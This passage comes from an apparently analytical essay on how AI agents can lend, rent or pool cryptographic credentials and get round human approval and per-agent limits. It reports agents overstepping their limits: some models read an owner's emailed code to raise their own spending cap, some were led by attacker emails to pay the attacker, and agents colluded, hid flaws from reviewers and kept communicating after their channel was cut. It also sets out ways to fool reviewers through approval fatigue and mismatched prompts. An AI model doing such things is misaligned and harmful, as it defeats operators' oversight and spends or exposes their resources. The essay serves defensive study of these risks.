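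Content checks have a different weakness: they enforce the operator's decision even when it is wrong. If an agent hides a flaw in a patch and the developer approves it, the hash of the flawed patch becomes the committed hash. A series of acceptable requests can also have an unacceptable result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal this, and that a full log reveals it only to someone who reconstructs what happened. It recommends showing the reviewer the combined consequence and tying the approval to the exact action. Ganesan's proposed phone approval would do the second for a release.

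### Approval fatigue

When neither a hash nor a rule can settle a request, the usual solution is to ask the user. NIST staff expect users to start clicking reflexively, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." An attacker could cause it by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful one. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach the operator.

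Anthropic measured the problem with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer. Even so, the drop during longer sessions is what we would expect from approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of the actions they approve are probably safe.

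Adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have helped little. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

Anthropic's 89% and the filter's approval of all 264 signing calls are compatible because the tasks were very different. Anthropic gave its testers and classifier commands that were clearly dangerous. With a request to sign an ordinary-looking file, the only danger may be that it is the wrong file. A classifier that recognises destructive commands may miss this, and so may a person who sees only the file name.

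People did better in a smaller study with fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. No attacker was involved. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and approved 96 of 238. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user might welcome an extra they hadn't requested. For example, most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

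Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw fewer prompts but blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions (39.6%). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent requested approval, and they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it suggests that letting users write rules achieves little if the rules mostly postpone the decision.

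Poor information makes fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do. A prompt to run a script may look routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains. Damien Miller had made a similar complaint about SSH confirmations, which at the time couldn't show which server the user was about to log in to. An attacker who knew when the user normally logged in could easily get their own request approved.

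Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, asks what "deny" means when the agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the developer refuses one signature, the agent might look for a different key, so the refusal needs to cover the action, not just the request.

Payload commitment reduces fatigue by removing the prompts. In the runs with a committed hash, the operator didn't have to approve any signing requests. An operator could extend this to an agent that writes its own patch by withholding the signing key until the patch is finished. The developer would then review the patch, commit its hash and start a new session to sign it. Developers may take more care over one decision about finished work than over a series of small approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of permission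 prompts, though plans may need changing more often. The developer could also still miss a flaw in the patch.

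## Lending and pooling among agents that cooperate

Payload commitment doesn't cover login challenges and other things that nobody could have approved in advance. An agent whose key is stored in hardware may sign whatever another agent sends it, and if the two cooperate, neither has to steal a key or deceive the other.

### Why hardware doesn't stop lending

The argument that non-exportable keys don't prevent lending has three premises:

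1. The relying party sees only a valid signature.
2. The device signs for any caller it has authorised.
3. That caller may be acting for someone else.

If all three are true, a relying party can accept a signature made for a party it never authorised, even though the key never left the device.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because a relying party may also see the request's network address, its time, and an attestation of the hardware that holds the key. The relying party can tell from the address if agent B is using proofs that agent A signed on another machine. But if B sends its whole request through A, the relying party sees A's address and an accurate attestation, and nothing it receives identifies B.

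An operator can weaken the second premise by putting checks in front of the key. A can then lend only the signatures that those checks allow:

what B can borrow from A = messages that the checks allow A to sign, and that A agrees to sign

If the operator has committed to a hash, agent A can sign only the one document that the operator has already approved, so lending that ability to agent B is nearly useless. If a rule allows payments under £100, A can make any number of £99 payments for B unless another rule limits the total.

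The third premise depends on what the caller is. Suppose A's whole program runs in a TEE with its key, as at the highest level of Ganesan's scale, and only A's code can request signatures. A malicious package elsewhere on the machine can get neither the key nor a signature. But B can still send A a message asking for a signature, and A can decide to help and sign. The attestation is still correct, because A's own unaltered code made the request. *AI Identity* notes more generally that a credential can prove which model is running and that a trusted operator issued the credential, but not that the agent is doing what its registered principal intends.

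The third premise would be false if the signing were done by a simpler program that signs a package only after finding a matching review record. That program doesn't read messages, so B can't ask it for a favour. B could ask an agent that reads bug reports and other agents' notes. The operator could try to stop A and B from communicating, but OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate through directory names soon after losing their message board.

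### Renting a key without trusting the owner

In an ordinary loan, A keeps the key and signs for B, but A may stop signing at any time or use the key in a way that spoils B's plans. If A hands over the key instead, A has to trust B not to keep it. Liquefaction, a wallet system built by Austgen and colleagues, removes both problems with an encumbered key. A program governs the key's use, so no person or agent controls it outright.

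A rental could work as follows:

1. A program in a TEE generates a key pair. The owner gets the public key but never sees the signing key.
2. The owner sets the terms. For example, the renter may sign votes until Friday, and the owner may not.
3. The renter checks an attestation of the program and its terms, then pays.
4. The program signs the renter's votes until Friday and refuses afterwards.

In the notation introduced earlier, for any vote m:

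before Friday: Γ(renter, m, st) = 1 and Γ(owner, m, st) = 0

after Friday: Γ(renter, m, st) = 0 and Γ(owner, m, st) = 1

The owner can't end the lease early, and the renter can't keep the key. If the terms allow it, the renter can also sublet access for the remaining time. Austgen and colleagues designed the system to show that many cryptocurrency applications wrongly assume that each key belongs to one person. Votes and tokens that their issuers meant to be non-transferable can be rented out, and the blockchain shows only ordinary signatures.

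Shutting A down ends an ordinary loan, but with an encumbered key the program in the TEE does the signing, so B could keep signing without A. To prevent that, the operator would have to revoke the credential or stop the machine that runs the program, which may belong to someone else. OpenAI's agents used nothing this elaborate in 2026, and agents that trust one another have little need for it. It would be more useful to agents that work for different owners and have no reason to trust each other.

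An agent also can't easily rent out a key that its operator created. The renter needs to know that no other copy exists, so the key has to be generated inside the TEE. To rent out its publishing rights, an agent would first have to register a new key with the package registry, and an operator can prevent this by keeping control of registration. The lease also depends on the TEE staying secure, because an owner with physical access to the machine might extract the key by attacking the TEE and then ignore the terms.

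### Proving that someone has the whole key

In 2023, Kelkar and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary signature may come from a TEE, or from a group with threshold shares, without any party having the whole key. According to *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a proof of complete knowledge shows that an eavesdropper has seen, or could have seen, the whole key. An encumbered wallet that gave such a proof would lose its guarantee, because a renter could no longer be sure that the owner had no copy of the key.

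One version makes the prover run a huge number of values through a hash function. It relies on the assumption, described in *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026), that a TEE or a group of share-holders can do only a fraction of this work in secret, so the prover has to do the rest in the open. The values are chosen so that those processed in the open are enough to reveal the key.

The Schnorr formula used earlier for threshold signing, s = r + c·d, shows how this is possible. If the prover has to try many values of c (the challenge) with the same one-time secret r, anyone who sees two responses can calculate the signing key d:

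d = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂) (mod q)

In a toy example with q = 13, d = 5 and r = 4, the challenges 2 and 7 give the responses 1 and 0. Then (1 − 0) / (2 − 7) = 5 (mod 13), which is the key d. A TEE that sent both responses to faster hardware outside would reveal the key.

Honest users also have to do all this hashing, and the early proposals suggested using outdated Bitcoin-mining machines for it. D'Antona and colleagues reduce the number of hashes needed by making the prover compute them one after another. Sequential hashing is especially hard for a group with threshold shares, because its members have to communicate repeatedly as they compute. The scheme could run on standard hardware, and a variant that needs a lot of memory gives better protection against TEEs.

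### Copy or rent

Complete knowledge has a drawback for a service that deals with agents, because an agent that has its whole key can copy it or post it on a message board. If nobody can extract the key, the holder can't copy it, but a program can rent it out on terms that everyone can rely on. A service can demand evidence that a key can't be copied or evidence that it can't be rented out this way, but no key can satisfy both demands.

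| What the service demands | Copying | Ordinary lending | Enforceable rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a valid signature | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Attestation that the key can't leave its module | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| A proof of complete knowledge | Possible | Possible | Prevented |

Copying is probably the bigger worry for most operators, because it takes one message, whereas a rental needs a TEE, a program and a key that the service will accept. Neither demand prevents ordinary lending.

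The conflict is also less absolute than it appears in the table, because a service can check *which* program governs a key. If a package registry accepts only keys attested to its own signing program, agents can't add a lease to that program, but they might still rent out access to it. If A logs in to the program with a password, for example, a TEE could change it to one that nobody else knows and become the program's only caller. To prevent this, the signing program would have to require something that no other program can supply, such as a person pressing a physical button or touching a fingerprint sensor.

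### An approval that a person can't hand over

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) use this in *I-HITL* to build what they call an "inalienable human-in-the-loop". Encumbered keys are part of the defence here, though they were the threat in Liquefaction, which two of the same researchers had worked on.

The service wants proof that a person approved an agent's action, even if the agent has taken over that person's computer. In the weak form, the proof is reliable as long as the person is honest. In the strong form, it is reliable even if the person tries to hand the job of approving to the agent. The difference depends on the key in the person's approval device:

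| Approval key | Honest person | Person who tries to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Not attested | Fails | Fails |
| Attested, but the person can extract it | Can work | Fails |
| Attested, and nobody can extract it | Can work | Can work |

A person who can extract the key can give it to the agent, and the service then can't tell the agent's approvals from the person's. Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of a Ledger Nano X, which stores cryptocurrency keys. A key derived from the recovery phrase that the owner keeps can support only the weak form. The device could support the strong form with a key that never leaves it, but Ledger's current apps don't offer this.

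The evidence a service needs depends on the risk. If the concern is rented votes, it needs proof that the voter has the whole key, but if the concern is absent supervisors, it needs proof that the supervisor does not have the whole key.

Breckenridge and colleagues gave ten models a cryptocurrency wallet from the company Circle, with a daily spending cap of 0.01 USDC (a digital dollar), and asked them to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each. Raising the cap required a one-time code that Circle emailed to the owner, and the agents could read the owner's email. With no attacker involved, nine of the ten models read the code and raised their own cap in at least one of their 20 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never did; it paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices.

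In another test, the agents were asked only to summarise the inbox, which contained messages from an attacker posing as the owner. Five models raised the cap and paid the attacker. These agents combined access to a wallet and a mailbox. Moving the wallet's key into hardware would not have stopped them, because Circle's service accepted the new cap. Circle has since warned customers against giving an agent access to both a wallet and a mailbox.

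Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can solve this if every message between the person and the service passes through a computer the agent controls. The agent can work out any reply the person would send and send it first. The person needs a separate device, but many familiar ones are inadequate. A USB security key, for example, has a button but no screen, so the agent can show the person one request while the button press approves another.

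Countersign, a prototype phone app, displays the action, requires a fingerprint or face scan for each approval, and signs with a key that can't leave the phone. On Android, the secure hardware enforces the scan. On an iPhone, the service has to trust the app and the operating system to enforce it. Countersign doesn't stop people from approving actions without reading them, and it assumes that an agent can't operate physical devices.

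A package registry could use a device like this to limit lending. If A asked to publish B's package, a person would have to approve that package on the phone. But the registry could not use the same method to establish that A, rather than B, wanted the package published, because A's decisions come from software that reads text B may have written. The formal definition counts any physical approval as the person's own, however carelessly given. If every signature A requests counts as A's own in the same way, a loan that A has agreed to passes the test.

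### Two wallets that pass as one person

Agents can also pool keys just by lending them. Rufini and Visconti showed this with the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app in which people will store official credentials. Each credential has its own key, which can't leave the phone's secure hardware. In their example, an employer asks for an identity card, which Alice has, and a university degree, which Bob has.

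1. The employer sends its request and a fresh challenge to a proxy that Alice and Bob control.
2. The proxy forwards the challenge to both phones.
3. Each phone signs it with the key for its own credential.
4. The proxy returns both credentials and both signatures in one response.

The European Commission's reference software accepted the response as coming from one person. The median time was 182 milliseconds with two Android phones on WiFi, compared with 139 milliseconds for an honest presentation of one credential on one of those phones. The employer could not detect the pooling from the delay.

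The weakness comes from a privacy measure. If all of Alice's credentials used one key, services could compare records and track her across them. The wallet's rules require a fresh key for each credential and recommend single-use copies. Because nothing connects Alice's own keys, the employer can't tell that Bob's key isn't one of hers.

Rufini and Visconti's countermeasure, CRESTA, ties the keys to one device without revealing which device it is. The wallet app first creates an "attest key" in the phone's secure hardware, whose only use is to certify other keys that the same app generates there. The company that provides the wallet lists keys together only if the same attest key certified them all. An issuer turns this list into a binding attestation, a signed credential that Alice presents along with the others. The employer applies one extra rule:

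accept only if the keys of the presented credentials = the keys disclosed in a valid binding attestation

Alice and Bob can't get a binding attestation for their two keys, because no attest key certifies keys in two phones.

Each binding attestation conceals its keys separately, so Alice can reveal only the ones she needs, and one attestation covers every combination of credentials. She still needs a new attestation for each presentation to avoid being tracked. The check took the employer's server an extra 0.42 milliseconds. Rufini and Visconti emulated the secure hardware in this test, so it shows that the check rejects a pooled response, but not how well the method works on real phones.

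CRESTA binds keys to hardware and relies on each secure device belonging to one person, but it doesn't stop someone from lending their phone to someone else.

The attack would carry over to agents easily, because they are usually online and a proxy that forwards challenges is a simple program. The countermeasure would need more work. One server's TPM may hold keys for twenty agents, so a binding attestation for that TPM would let any two of them pass as one. An operator could instead give each agent its own attest key and have the runtime, rather than the agent, control it. Each copy of an agent would also need its own attest key because, as *AI Identity* notes, a credential can't prove that an agent's identity is unique across instances.

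Even then, CRESTA would help only when one service receives both credentials, which didn't happen in the earlier example of the leaked customer records.

Some services also need the opposite guarantee, that two keys belong to different agents. An example is a registry that requires signatures from an author and a separate reviewer. A missing binding attestation doesn't show that the agents are different, because a single agent with both keys could withhold it. The operator would have to certify that the keys belong to separate agents, which still wouldn't show that the reviewer reviewed honestly.

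### Making sharing costly

A service that can't prevent sharing might try to discourage it. In their 2001 paper *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya build all of a user's credentials around one master secret, so two users with different secrets can't combine their credentials to pass as one. A user could still lend credentials, so the paper adds two deterrents.

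One makes the master secret unlock something valuable outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account. Not every user has such a key, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also introduce all-or-nothing sharing, in which a user who gives away one credential gives away all of them. When the user joins organisation i, the user encrypts the secrets sᵢ for that organisation with a public key X, whose private half is the master secret x:

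Eᵢ = Encrypt(X, sᵢ); sᵢ = Decrypt(x, Eᵢ)

The user proves that Eᵢ contains the right secrets without revealing them, and the organisation publishes Eᵢ with the rest of the credential's data. A friend who gets x can look up every Eᵢ and recover the secrets needed to use the user's other credentials. Because the encrypted secrets include x itself, the scheme needs encryption that stays secure when a key is used to encrypt itself.

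The deterrent applies only if the user reveals x. In Holt's cinema example, Bob could answer the cinema's checks for Alice without telling her any secret, and he would lose nothing. A loan in which the owner does the signing is thus an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that letting a friend use a credential *once* gives the friend all of them. The deterrent also doesn't affect an agent whose master secret is in hardware, because the agent can't reveal it. All-or-nothing sharing therefore discourages copying, which hardware prevents more directly, but it doesn't discourage lending.

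It also assumes that the holder minds the loss. In an earlier paper on pseudonym systems, Lysyanskaya et al. warned that a dishonest registration authority could admit "users who have nothing to lose in the outside world". Many agents may be in this position from the start. An agent has no bank account of its own, its credentials usually belong to its operator, and it may stop running when its task ends. An agent that lets another copy its credential also keeps the use of it unless someone notices and revokes the credential.

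An agent that still needs its credentials to finish a task has something to lose by sharing them, but this may not be enough to stop it, since some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks to help the group. Agents don't share everything on request either. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another to reveal a secret such as a deployment token, and the target often refused before giving in. That doesn't establish whether the target cared about losing the token or was only following a rule. A better test would give agents a credential they need for their own work, tell some of them that they will lose all their other access if they share it, and compare how often each group shares.

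The operator minds the loss but doesn't decide whether to share. If an operator has ten agents with ten credentials each, all-or-nothing sharing means one careless agent exposes ten credentials instead of one. It also makes deliberate sharing easier, because the agents could exchange all hundred credentials by posting only ten secrets.

### Can custody keep many agents from becoming one actor?

The case for careful custody sometimes rests on a larger claim, that it can stop a group of agents from turning into a single actor. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

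1. Agents become one actor when each of them can use the authority of all.
2. To use another agent's authority, an agent needs that agent's key or its signatures.
3. Hardware or a broker can withhold the key, and checks on each request can limit the signatures.
4. Each agent is therefore confined to little more than its own authority, and the group remains many actors.

The third premise depends on the checks, and the attested agent that does favours for B shows how they can fail. But the main objection is to the first premise, because agents can act together while each uses only its own credential.

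Suppose a company assigns writing, reviewing and publishing code to three separate agents to prevent flawed releases. The author hides a flaw in the code, the reviewer knowingly approves it, and the publisher releases it because the review is in order. The safeguard fails even though no agent has copied or borrowed a key.

Agents that cooperate may not need to exchange messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes open discussion of strategy from covert signalling and from tacit collusion, in which agents converge by observing one another's actions. It also describes agents that influence each other only through a shared environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they left notes in the package repository. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents may together leak data through tool calls that each look harmless.

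The claim also assumes that the agents start out as separate actors. If the author and reviewer are instances of one model, they may share a blind spot or a goal without coordinating. *AI Identity* points out that human conspirators have to find willing participants, whereas someone who wants many agents on their side needs only enough computing power to run them.

These objections defeat the claim as stated, but defenders of careful custody can still make the weaker claim that even if the agents cooperate, their authority stays limited and their actions attributable.

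The bound is clearest when the operator starts stopping agents. Let Pᵢ be the set of actions that agent i's own credentials permit. However well the agents cooperate, the group can do no more than

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

where ∪ means everything in any of the sets. Copying doesn't enlarge this total, but it gives every agent all of it. Suppose ten agents can each send £100 a day. The group can send £1,000 a day, whether or not the agents have copied one another's credentials. If the operator stops nine of them without revoking anything, the last agent can send £100 a day with its own credential, but £1,000 if it has copies of the others. If the agents had only lent signatures, the limit would be £100, because the lenders would no longer be running. An encumbered key would be an exception, since it can go on signing without its owner.

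Attribution is more limited, because when A signs for B, the log may record only A. The operator can still see which agent to stop, which would not be possible if the key had been copied. Ganesan wants records to also tie every action to the person who authorised it.

*AI Identity* suggests research on having both sides sign when a task is handed over, so that each agent's signature covers who gave it the task and any agent it passes the task to. Cooperating agents could leave this record incomplete. But if services refused requests without such a record, an agent A making a request for agent B would have to name B or present the request as its own. If A hid B's role, an investigator who later found B's message would have evidence that A had given a false account.

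Both parts of the reply fail if one of the agents can create new authority. An administrator can open accounts, as OpenAI's agents did, and grant permissions, so the group's total authority is no longer fixed. An agent with an issuer key can mint tokens in any name. An operator who relies on the bound has to prevent every agent in the group from creating accounts, registering keys or issuing tokens. The bound also takes effect too slowly to prevent a single harmful act. Customers may have installed the flawed release, for example, before the operator stops anyone.
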